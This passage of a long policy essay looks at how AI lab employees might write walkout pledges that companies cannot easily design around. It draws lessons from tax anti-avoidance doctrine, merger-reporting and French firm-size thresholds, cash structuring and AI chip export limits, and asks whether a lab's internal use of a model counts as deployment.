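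The favorable cases can show that staff objections sometimes cause a company enough trouble to change a decision, but not how often, because reporters hear about contracts that companies drop after a public fight and rarely about objections that companies ignore. None of these cases involved a pledge to act if a specified event occurred.

Without a shared trigger for resigning, employees can leave at different times, as they did after Google's April contract. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal, but did not resign until October. Alex Turner had left months earlier. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report that several more people had recently resigned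 or were leaving. Google therefore never had to deal with all the departures at once. With a shared trigger, these employees might have resigned in the same week, or it might have become clear how few were willing to leave.

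## The view that the line should be written for its purpose

Employees who publish an exact figure can add an anti-avoidance clause, which treats a design-around as if it had crossed the line. Signers still have one obvious point at which to act, but the company must also consider the risk of a walkout at 9 × 10^25 operations. In the model, the clause should raise q, the chance of a walkout over a design-around, without requiring the signers to guess which design-around the company will choose.

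Tax law has long dealt with this problem. Tax rules have to be exact enough to follow, and people can save a lot of money by finding gaps in them. Courts and legislatures have developed ways to close unforeseen gaps, and employees could borrow some of these methods.

### Substance over form

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), five years after Holmes's remark about going as close to the line as you can, the US Supreme Court ruled against a taxpayer who had followed the terms of the statute. The justices ruled this way even though they recognized a right to reduce one's taxes by lawful means, citing the same case in which Holmes had made his remark.

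Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares herself, but if United had handed them over, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In what Congress called a "reorganization," though, a company could transfer assets to a second company under the same owners' control, and the owners could receive the second company's shares without paying tax on them at that point. So on September 18, 1928, Gregory set up a company called Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, while the tax authorities wanted to tax the whole sale price as a dividend.

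The justices put her motive aside and asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". Congress had meant the reorganization of a business. Averill had no business, existed for six days and did nothing except pass on the shares, so the Court disregarded it and upheld the larger tax bill.

Employees could use the same reasoning without having to prove what executives were thinking. In the sample pledge, it would disqualify the two-page report by an evaluator who never had proper access to the model, because that is a report in form only. It would be less useful against a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, because that run produces a model that does real work, whereas Averill was an empty shell.

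The appeals court in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) had already held that facts can fit the dictionary definition of every term in a statute and still fall outside what Congress meant. But it also accepted that the more detailed a statute becomes, the less room judges have to interpret it. Pledges have the same problem. Each added definition closes one gap but makes it easier for the company to argue that the signers meant to permit whatever they left out.

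### Linked steps

The Supreme Court also treated Gregory's moves over those six days as one "preconceived plan". American courts have since developed this idea into the step transaction doctrine, under which a judge can combine a series of steps and tax the overall result. They have used three tests:

- **Binding commitment:** when the taxpayer took the first step, a commitment to take the later ones already existed.
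- **End result:** the taxpayer planned the steps from the start as parts of a single transaction.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

Whether a lab has crossed the line can depend on which test the signers use. Suppose a lab trains a model for 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, then trains it for another 6 × 10^25 and argues that neither run exceeded 10^26. Under the binding-commitment test, the lab can keep the runs separate by not formally committing to the second in advance. Under the end-result test, a schedule listing both runs would be enough to combine them. The interdependence test requires no evidence of anyone's plans, but the lab might keep the runs separate by showing that the model was already worth selling after the first. A pledge that covers "steps in a single plan" adopts the end-result test, which suits employees who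 can see project schedules but not board minutes.

### Britain's general anti-abuse rule

Britain spent years closing tax schemes one at a time. Some employers paid staff in gold bullion or platinum sponge to avoid social security contributions, and when the government shut down one version, advisers produced another. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel's first ruling* (2017) quotes the minister Dawn Primarolo conceding in 2004 that the government could not always anticipate "the ingenuity and inventiveness of the avoidance industry".

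Parliament adopted a general anti-abuse rule, or GAAR, in the *Finance Act 2013*. It applies if a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement and the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax rules in question. Relevant circumstances include whether the result fits the policy behind those rules, whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer intended to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Any larger set of arrangements it belongs to is also relevant. Where the GAAR applies, the tax authority, HMRC, can make "just and reasonable" adjustments to cancel the advantage.

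Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. Clifford Chance's *The draft GAAR* (2012) traces it to a 2011 report by the barrister Graham Aaronson, who proposed to protect any arrangement that one could reasonably regard as a reasonable choice under the tax acts. The double wording favors the taxpayer because, as an HMRC official explained in Tax Journal's *Draft GAAR* (2012), the test is whether someone could regard a course as reasonable, not whether it is reasonable. An official who thinks a scheme is unreasonable therefore has to clear it if a sensible person could disagree.

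HMRC has to put a case to an independent advisory panel before it can issue a final notice, as Pinsent Masons' *The UK's General Anti-Abuse Rule* explains. The panel gave its first opinion in July 2017, on a scheme in which employees received gold and took on an obligation to an employee trust. Accountancy Age's *HMRC invokes GAAR to clamp down on gold bullion tax avoidance schemes* (2017) reports that the panel thought the only point of using gold was to save tax. The panel called this "abnormal and contrived" and sided with HMRC, though the taxpayers could still go to court.

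This approach could cover the smaller training run. The panel could accept that employees had received real gold and still ask why anyone would pay them that way.

### Turner's framework

Alex Turner, the drafter who expected Google's cloud division to exploit any loophole, tried to write such wording for an AI company. In early 2026 he used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, and he later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The proposal would have governed the company's own contracts and did not commit employees to stop work.

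It sets two standards for AI that the company provides to military, intelligence and police bodies:

- **Human control over force:** no system may use the company's AI to select and engage targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each engagement. Defenses against incoming missiles are exempt.
- **No untargeted profiling:** nobody may use the AI to draw up profiles or risk scores of individuals from bulk data unless specific facts already justify looking at that person. The framework makes some exceptions for armed conflict abroad.

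Turner wrote many of the definitions to block a particular excuse. If a system recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them, it fails the first standard even with a human nominally in charge. Under the second standard, data that an agency buys from a broker counts as bulk data, whatever the agency's own rules define as "collection". The company "knows" about a misuse if it failed to inquire when it had facts that would have led a reasonable person to do so.

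Turner added a rule of interpretation to cover excuses he hadn't foreseen. Reviewers would read the first standard "in light of its purpose" and resolve ambiguous cases in favor of coverage. Unlike double reasonableness, which gives British taxpayers the benefit of the doubt, Turner's rule would give the company none. That makes sense for a contract review that takes a few weeks, but it would be harsher in a pledge, where a doubtful case could stop work for three months.

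A seven-member review body would apply the standards. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that handle defense or public-sector work. It would have ten business days to review a sensitive contract before signing, with one possible extension of ten more. Its findings would be advisory, and the chief scientist or chief executive could override them with a written explanation. The findings would stay confidential, but an annual report to all AI staff would give the number of overrides. Leaders could dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

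An override would therefore add only one more entry to a yearly count, which may not deter the company much. Employees could strengthen the deterrent by pledging to leave overridden projects together. Under the framework, anyone assigned to a covered project could ask for its status, and if it was "non-compliant, leadership override", the company could not require that person to stay. That status would give the pledge a definite trigger. The company could still abolish the body that the pledge depends on, so the pledge would also have to treat a notice of dissolution as a trigger.

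Google never adopted any of this. Turner says he suggested to Jeff Dean in March that Dean lead the review body, and that Dean didn't take up the idea. In April he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Members of their teams seemed excited about it but told him an answer would take months. Before he got one, Google signed a contract allowing "any lawful government purpose". Turner admits that readers can't verify his account of private conversations. He also reports that legal experts praised the draft, but no company has yet had a reason to look for loopholes in it, so its wording is untested.

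### A clause for the sample pledge

The sample pledge could borrow from both the British rule and Turner's draft by adding a second paragraph:

> The purpose of this pledge is to keep the company from using any unreviewed model that could speed up AI research. If the company uses such a model without meeting the condition above, we will act as if it had, unless a reasonable person who knew the facts could regard its conduct as a reasonable way to comply. Steps in a single plan count as one step. Three people from outside the company, named below, will decide by majority within 14 days of a request from 20 signers.

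Suppose a lab has planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. A week after the pledge appears, it cuts the run to 9 × 10^25, spends heavily to recover the lost performance, and uses the unreviewed model for its own AI research. The original trigger isn't met, because the run stayed below 10^26. The panel then asks whether the model could speed up AI research, and the lab's decision to use it for that is good evidence that it could.

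The panel then considers reasonableness. The lab says it cut the run to save money, but the panel finds that recovering the performance cost more than the cut saved. Like the British panel with the gold, it can see no reason for the smaller run except to stay under the figure. The lab could also have complied by waiting for the evaluator's report. The panel finds that no reasonable person could call what the lab did compliance, and the signers stop work.

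If the lab had planned a run of 9 × 10^25 before the pledge existed, the signers would not walk out, though they could publish a revised figure. The model would still be unreviewed and just as useful for research, but a reasonable person could argue that the signers had chosen 10^26 themselves and the lab had done nothing to get around it.

Both results depend on the lab's earlier plans, which the panel may never see. Under the British rule, HMRC must prove abuse, but it has legal powers to obtain records. Employees have no such powers, so they might state that the panel will assume any plans the company withholds would count against it. They are free to do this because they are withdrawing only their own work, although this assumption would hurt a company with innocent reasons for secrecy.

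### Judges, false alarms and nervous signers

Somebody has to apply such a clause. In a book passage that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that a board given that job "probably wouldn't do the right thing" under real pressure. He also thought that people who write principles years ahead will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency, and with equity and friendships at stake.

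A pledge panel has an easier task than the boards Hassabis had in mind, because it only has to tell signers whether to act, not stop the company itself. Its decision would also give signers a focal point when a training run uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But panels can be timid, as Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel was even though it had legal backing.

False alarms are a more serious problem. When Parliament was considering the GAAR, Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012) warned that a test of reasonableness would make normal tax planning considerably more uncertain. A lab could likewise provoke a walkout unintentionally by choosing a cheaper training method. Double reasonableness reduces this risk, and the signers could reduce it further by letting the company ask the panel for clearance beforehand. The British rule similarly counts it in a taxpayer's favor if HMRC had already accepted the practice.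 A pledge should require the panel to answer in writing, though, because companies may treat silence as approval.

The model shows why this matters. With B = 100, L = 150 and a = 10, as before, invented values for q and for r, the chance of a mistaken walkout, give these results:

| Pledge | q | r | Value of staying back | Value of the detour | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Detour |
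| Figure and clause, each signer judges alone | 0.75 | 0.2 | −30 | −22.5 | Detour |
| Figure and clause, panel decides | 0.75 | 0.05 | −7.5 | −22.5 | Staying back |

In the middle row, the clause makes employees far more likely to walk out over a detour, but it still doesn't deter the company, because staying back from the line has also become risky. The panel changes the result only by making mistakes rarer.

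A test strict enough to prevent false alarms will let some detours through. Tax Research UK's *The general anti-abuse rule is a step in the right direction* (2013) complained that the British rule's design would leave the arrangements of Google and Amazon untouched. A large lab could probably find a respectable expert to defend almost any training decision. Signers could instead ask only whether the conduct was reasonable, which would cover more detours but also more innocent decisions. That would help only if it raised q by more than r.

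Some employees will sign a promise about 10^26 operations but not one that lets three strangers decide when they stop work. Losing them lowers L, the cost of a walkout. With the panel's values of q and r, the company prefers the detour once L falls below about 129, so the clause no longer deters it if the signers it drives away account for more than a seventh of that cost. But without the clause, the 10^26 figure would deter the same detour only if L were at least 450, so a smaller group with the clause can still achieve more than a larger group without it.

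The organizers could also offer two levels of commitment. Everyone would promise to act on the figure, and those willing would also promise to act on the panel's decision. The company would then face the full group if it crossed the line openly and a smaller group if it worked around it. The organizers should publish both counts, because a company that saw only the total might overestimate support for the clause until the first dispute.

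### Keeping part of the line private

Another way to make the line harder to design around is to hide part of it. The signers could announce that their compute limit lies somewhere below 10^26 and leave the exact figure with a trustee in a sealed document. If they also published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document's text, they could later prove that they hadn't changed it.

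Suppose the company thinks the hidden limit is equally likely to be 3, 5, 7 or 9 × 10^25, and expects a walkout only if it exceeds the limit. A run of 8 × 10^25 would exceed three of the four figures, so the chance of a walkout is 0.75 and the detour is worth −22.5. The company could shrink the run to 4 × 10^25, which exceeds only one. If the further loss of performance raised a from 10 to 40, the detour would be worth 100 − 40 − 37.5 = 22.5, and the company would take it. The signers could have deterred both runs by publishing the lowest figure, 3 × 10^25, but they would then have promised to act over more models that might be harmless.

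Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a lab that means to comply could accidentally exceed a limit it doesn't know, which raises r. If hundreds of signers know the figure, it will probably leak, and if only the trustee knows it, the signers have promised to give up three months of capabilities work on terms they haven't read.

Some things are safer to keep secret than the line itself. Turner's framework would show AI staff the standards and the number of overrides but keep the review body's deliberations confidential. He also included provisions he was willing to lose in negotiation, such as the review body's right to take a dispute to the board. A drafter gains nothing by announcing which provisions he would give up. Signers could also keep quiet about how they expect to learn of a violation, since a company that knew which records they were watching could move the work elsewhere.

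An anti-avoidance clause openly creates some of the same uncertainty. The company knows what the signers want to prevent and how to comply, but can't be sure how the panel will judge a run that stops just short of the figure. HMRC takes a similar approach with the GAAR. It publishes guidance with examples, and courts must take into account the parts that the advisory panel has approved (HMRC, 2020). A pledge could also include a few worked examples, provided it said that they weren't a complete list.

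## How far firms go to avoid thresholds set by law

Pessimists expect companies to design around almost any published line, while people who think a known line still constrains a company expect this less often. Neither side can count cases at AI labs, but economists have measured how thousands of firms responded to two legal thresholds, one for reporting US mergers and one for the duties of French employers. The evidence on two other thresholds, for cash deposits in the United States and AI chips sold to China, comes from court cases, product specifications and successive versions of the rules, which show clearly what people did but not how many did it.

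### Mergers too small to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies of large mergers and wait before closing them. *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this lets the agencies decide whether to object while the firms are still separate. Before the Act, companies rushed through "midnight mergers" and then dragged out the litigation. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) notes that the government spent 17 years challenging El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival.

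The Act uses the size of a deal as a proxy for the harm it could do to competition, which works badly in small local markets. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* describes places with only two dialysis clinics, each worth $3–5 million, where one could buy the other and create a monopoly without having to report the deal.

In 2001 the threshold for reporting mergers rose abruptly from $10–15 million, depending on how one measures it, to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to study what firms do when they no longer have to report. Among the newly exempt deals, he compared mergers within an industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with other mergers, before and after 2001. He did the same for deals large enough to need reporting throughout. Mergers within an industry rose sharply only among the newly exempt deals, whereas a general wave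 of mergers between competitors would have appeared in both size groups.

Wollmann (2018), in the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, estimates an increase of about 324 same-industry mergers a year. The estimate falls to 235 without deals worth more than $150 million, and to 241 without the software industry. Notifications of newly exempt mergers fell from an average of 1,732 a year to 5, and investigations fell from 160 to 12. The extra mergers affected more than $50 billion of US output over ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

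Most of these firms didn't have to avoid the rule, because Congress had exempted them. Their mergers were no more legal than before, but the agencies had become much less likely to notice them. The old reporting duty had deterred hundreds of mergers a year without the agencies having to challenge them. The study therefore supports the view that a known line constrains companies, as long as they expect someone to notice when they cross it.

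Some firms adjusted their deals to stay below the reporting threshold. Wollmann found no cluster just below $50 million, and he points out that the Act forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to avoid reporting. But a cluster would have been hard to see there, because people like round numbers and 293 deals were valued at exactly $50,000,000. From 2005 the threshold rose each year with the size of the economy, so it was no longer a round number. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold.

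*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), an earlier summary by the same researchers, gives good reasons to think the clustering was deliberate. The cluster of deals moved each year with the threshold. There was no cluster at the following year's threshold, and none in the hotel and real estate industries, whose deals are always exempt.

Buyers got under the line by lowering the price and compensating the sellers in other ways. They more often used earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the acquired business performs and give the buyer some discretion in valuing the deal. They also extended liability insurance for the target's directors, agreed to absorb more losses before claiming damages, and were more likely to keep the target's chief executive. A lab that cut its training compute and recovered the lost performance in other ways would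 make a similar exchange.

Stapp objected that the 2019 study could not show that the extra mergers did any harm. Its industry categories were far broader than real markets, and the agencies blocked so few mergers (about 13 a year before the change and 9 after) that any effect on blocking would be hard to detect. Wollmann later answered the objection for one industry, dialysis, by studying about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them reportable. When a reportable purchase would have made a local market highly concentrated, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) forced the buyer to give up clinics in up to 90% of cases. When the purchase was exempt, the rate was close to zero, even if the purchase created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%.

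Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, found less research spending and weaker competition after unreported purchases of public companies, where price manipulation is unlikely. A badly placed threshold can therefore allow the harm it was meant to prevent, even when no one manipulates a price and every firm complies.

Companies also made exempt deals harder to find. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann) reports that 59.7% of the mergers in the main commercial database had no published value. Many antitrust lawyers warn clients that announcing a deal can alert the agencies, and after 2001 the number of deals with unpublished values rose by nearly 50% relative to the rest. Researchers could work out some of the missing values because US accounting rules require public companies to report their total cash spending on acquisitions each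 year. If a company reports $40 million and made only one purchase, the price was $40 million. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) used this method to estimate that public companies made $2.3 trillion of undisclosed mergers between 2002 and 2016.

### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect using tax records for 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Far more firms reported 49 employees than 50. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size the next year. 12% of them did, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and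 2% of firms with 52.

The economists' method relies on the fact that, in many countries, the number of firms plotted against firm size on logarithmic scales falls close to a straight line. The French data follow such a line until the high 40s, bulge just before 50 employees, dip until about 59, and then follow a lower parallel line. In the economists' model, the bulge comes from firms that stop at 49 to avoid the duties, and the lower line comes from larger firms that employ fewer people because each worker costs more. From the size of the drop, they estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor would. They estimated the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

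On this account, French firms actually reduced what the law regulated by employing fewer people. A lab that responded to a pledge in the same way would train a weaker model, and the employees who made the pledge would have little reason to object.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that much of this apparent restraint was under-reporting. Employers declare their own headcount in the tax records and face no tax penalty for a wrong figure. When the researchers rebuilt the headcount from payroll records, which firms must file for each employee and which carry heavy fines for errors, the spike at 49 disappeared.

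The share of firms declaring fewer employees than their payroll showed jumped from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, a pattern that careless counting wouldn't produce. Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared number of employees passed 49, but barely changed when the real number did. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

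These firms had exceeded the threshold and hidden it, like the lab that falsifies the size of a training run. They would have looked the same in the tax records as firms that had actually stayed small.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much, since employers who lie to the authorities risk large fines and prison. They also obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because the estimates depend mainly on the smaller number of firms above 50 employees and not on the spike. Askenazy and colleagues reply that such estimates assume firms above the threshold obey the law, when many firms that declared 50 or more employees had no works council. Researchers still dispute how much the threshold holds back hiring, but the spike is poor evidence that it does.

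### Cash deposits under $10,000

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The amount is a proxy for tax evasion and money laundering, and it is easy to get around because someone with $50,000 can make six smaller deposits. For years it was unclear whether splitting deposits this way broke any law, since the duty to report fell on the bank. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man who had split a purchase of bank checks into amounts below the limit, because no rule forbade customers from doing so.

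In 1986 Congress made such splitting, known as structuring, a crime in itself. Prosecutors must show that the person meant to evade the report, but not that the money came from crime. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank in a limousine the casino had provided, buying checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the jury did not have to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Later that year Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge.

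Nobody can say how much cash people split into smaller deposits, because those who succeed leave no report. Banks look for patterns, such as repeated deposits of $9,500, and must report suspicious ones to the government. But innocent customers can produce the same patterns. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized more than $35,000 from a family grocery in Michigan that often deposited slightly less than $10,000. The store's insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, and the government eventually returned the money.

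In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten. This suggests that many of the people affected weren't laundering money, though they may still have been guilty of structuring, which is an offense even when the money is legal. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting these seizures to money that came from crime or that someone had structured to conceal another crime.

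### Chips built to fit the export limits

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that could train advanced AI. Under the main limit, a chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600.

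A month later Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance and a link speed of 400. In 2023 it likewise cut the link speed of its newer chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. A chip needed a license only if it reached both figures, so Nvidia only had to lower one.

This is a plain case of design-around, since Nvidia hid nothing and stated that the chip met the government's test. Slower links between chips matter when thousands of them work on one model, but engineers can partly compensate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Those orders don't show how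 much the limits hurt China, because nobody knows what the companies would have bought without them.

The Commerce Department rewrote the rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800 based on processing performance alone, and it added limits on performance relative to a chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just below a new limit of 2,400. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, so Nvidia gave up much of what the rule was meant to restrict. But the chip had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20, but agreed that summer to let sales resume.

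### How long rule-makers took to respond

| Threshold | When the problem began or became visible | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger reports | 2001, when the threshold rose | No federal reduction, though some states now require their own notices | 25 years so far |
| French firm size | 2010, when researchers published the mismatch between tax and payroll data | A 2019 law applied some duties only after five consecutive years above the threshold | 9 years |
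| US cash reports | 1972, when the reporting rule took effect | Structuring became a crime in 1986 | 14 years |
| AI chip exports | November 2022, when the A800 appeared | The October 2023 rewrite | 11 months |

The slow responses have different causes. The merger threshold has kept rising and is now $134 million, according to Wollmann's account of the dialysis study. The FTC expanded the information companies must supply when reporting a merger, but a Texas court struck down that rule about a year later, and in 2026 the agency was appealing and considering a new one. The French law reduced firms' motive for understating their headcounts, since a brief rise in staff no longer brings duties such as profit-sharing, but it didn't improve how headcounts are checked.

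The chip rule changed fastest because the department could amend it without Congress, and because it concerned a few products from one company, which had published their specifications. Even so, customers had almost a year to place orders.

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, tried to shorten the delay in December 2023 by warning chip companies in advance. If they redesigned a chip around a particular line so that it still enabled Chinese AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 went on sale anyway, and the government took more than a year to act against it. An anti-avoidance clause in a pledge would risk a similar delay if the signers had no procedure for applying it.

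### Employees compared with regulators

The dialysis study suggests that finding out in time matters more than the powers that regulators have and employees lack, such as demanding records, imposing penalties and changing the rule. The FTC had the same legal authority over exempt purchases as over reportable ones. But it forced buyers to give up clinics in up to 90% of the worst reportable cases and in almost none of the exempt ones, mainly because it learned of the reportable deals before they closed. If q, the chance of a walkout over a detour, varied as widely, the detour in the worked example would be worth 90 to the company at q = 0 and −45 at q = 0.9.

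Employees could have an advantage here because some of them must reserve the chips and schedule the work for a large training run, so they will know about it weeks or months before any regulator would. The French case is a warning against relying on this. Employees benefit from works councils and profit-sharing, and could in principle have counted their coworkers, but Askenazy and colleagues suggest that they often went by the declared figure because it was public and the legal one was hard to calculate. Before 2019, the legal count used monthly full-time equivalents, and a firm had to be above the threshold for 12 months within three years. Training compute is no easier to add up, especially for staff who see only their own part of a project.

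In both measured cases, researchers detected avoidance by using payroll filings in France and cash-flow statements in the United States, which firms kept for other purposes and had reason to keep accurately. The nearest equivalents at a lab are the chip hours charged to a project and the electricity the lab's data centers use. Signers would do better to ask for those records than for an official estimate of training compute, which a lab could understate to stay below a threshold, as a firm could with the headcount on a French tax return.

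Signers also don't have to prove anything; they can stop work because they find the company's explanation unconvincing. Prosecutors in a structuring case must prove why someone split a deposit, and Ratzlaf went free for a time because of what he knew about the law. But acting on a pattern alone can lead to mistakes, as the grocery seizure shows, and in the model it raises r, the chance of a mistaken walkout.

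The ban on manipulating merger values shows that an anti-avoidance clause can't prevent avoidance by itself. The ban was already in force when Kepler and colleagues found a cluster of deals just below the threshold. Wollmann had presumed that violators would face very large penalties, but the agencies don't receive reports of deals below the threshold, so they have little reason to examine how the parties set the price. A clause in a pledge would have the same weakness if the signers learned of a training run only when the company announced the model.

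The biggest difference between employees and regulators is that employees supply the labor for the activity they want to limit. The sellers, executives and lawyers who priced a merger below the threshold all stood to gain from it. At a lab, the people who would have to recover the performance lost by shrinking a training run may have signed the pledge, and they could refuse that task without waiting for the trigger. That would raise a, the cost of the detour. None of the four cases includes such a refusal, so this is only a possibility. Many lab employees also own shares in their company, so unlike FTC officials, they have a financial interest in accepting the detour.

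The measured rates don't carry over to labs. If 100 deals would normally fall in the band just below the threshold and 140 do, the excess is 40%, and about 29% of the deals in the band (40 of 140) are there because of the threshold. Neither figure is the share of companies that avoid the rule, because both leave out the companies that crossed the threshold and filed a report. Buying a small competitor is also a routine decision, whereas a lab choosing how to train its next frontier model has far more money at stake and far more people watching.

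### Data that would settle the question for AI labs

Detecting a cluster of models just below a published compute limit would take years. Suppose labs avoided the limit at the same rate as the merging firms, so that the band just below it held 40% more models than expected. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 25 models expected, the standard deviation is 5 and the excess is 10, which is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If five labs each trained two models a year in that band, a generous assumption, reaching 25 would take two and a half years.

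An outside evaluator who could compare training plans from before the pledge with the runs that took place, both at the lab with the pledge and at one without, would get an answer sooner. Suppose both labs had planned runs of 2 × 10^26 operations, and after the pledge only the lab that made it cut its run to 9 × 10^25. A change in chip prices or training methods should have affected both labs, so the pledge would be the likely cause. This applies Wollmann's design to labs instead of mergers, but with only two labs, a single unrelated decision could produce the same result.

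The evaluator would then have to test whether the smaller model was as good at AI research as the planned one was expected to be. If it was much worse, the lab would have done less of what the pledgers feared, which would resemble Nvidia's cut to the H20's processing performance. If it was about as good and the lab used it without a report, the pledge would have changed the training run without preventing the outcome they feared, as with Nvidia's A800.

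The evaluator could also adapt Kepler and colleagues' check against the next year's threshold by looking for runs that stop just short of a figure nobody has pledged to act on, such as 5 × 10^25. If labs cut their planned runs to just below that figure as often as to just below 10^26, the pledge probably isn't why they stop short of 10^26.

Labs hold nearly all of these data and have little reason to release them during a dispute. Before one starts, signers could ask the company to deposit its training plans with an outside evaluator every quarter. The evaluator would publish only whether later runs departed from the plans. A company that expected to comply would lose little by agreeing, provided it trusted the evaluator to keep the plans secret.

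## Whether use inside the company counts as deployment

The sample pledge applies only if the company "deploys" an unreviewed model. Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and never offers it to customers. Its engineers use the model to write code, and its researchers use it to design and run experiments and to prepare training data for the next model. No outside evaluator has examined the model. When the signers object, the company replies that it hasn't deployed anything, because nobody outside the company has access.

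This is just what the signers wanted to prevent. A public release would have added other dangers, but the lab can speed up its own research without customers. If "deploys" means public release, the pledge delays sales but still permits that research.

Labs already use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Amodei's statement that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

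The version that staff use can also be riskier than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper, who work at MIT, note that labs often run in-house "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read the company's code, change experimental code or start training runs. When customers misuse a model or find it behaving strangely, some complain, and researchers and reporters investigate. People outside the company can't do this with a model they have never seen.

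How much a lab gives up by taking this detour depends on what it wants the model for. In the worked example, going ahead is worth 100 to the company and a walkout costs it 150. If 60 of the 100 comes from selling the model sooner and 40 from using it for research sooner, a lab that uses the model in-house and delays sales until the evaluator reports gives up the 60. The detour is then worthwhile only if q, the chance of a walkout, is below about 0.27. If research accounts for 90 of the 100, the lab gives up only 10, and the limit rises to 0.6. A lab that had already decided the model was too dangerous to sell gives up nothing.

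In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected research to become the larger share of internal use. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a lab that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. The report suggests that companies may then cut back on outside access to protect their lead. If so, as models improve, labs will give up less by keeping a model internal to avoid a red line on deployment.

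### Two meanings of "deploy"

The signers could argue that "deploys" already covers internal use. Stix and colleagues treat internal deployment as one kind of deployment, in which a company makes a system available only to itself. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a company only needs to show that the narrower reading is also possible.

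Labs' own language helps the signers more. Anthropic describes "deploying an early version of the model for widespread internal use" in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public document on the model's abilities and risks. An executive at a company that writes this way would struggle to argue that only released models count as deployed.

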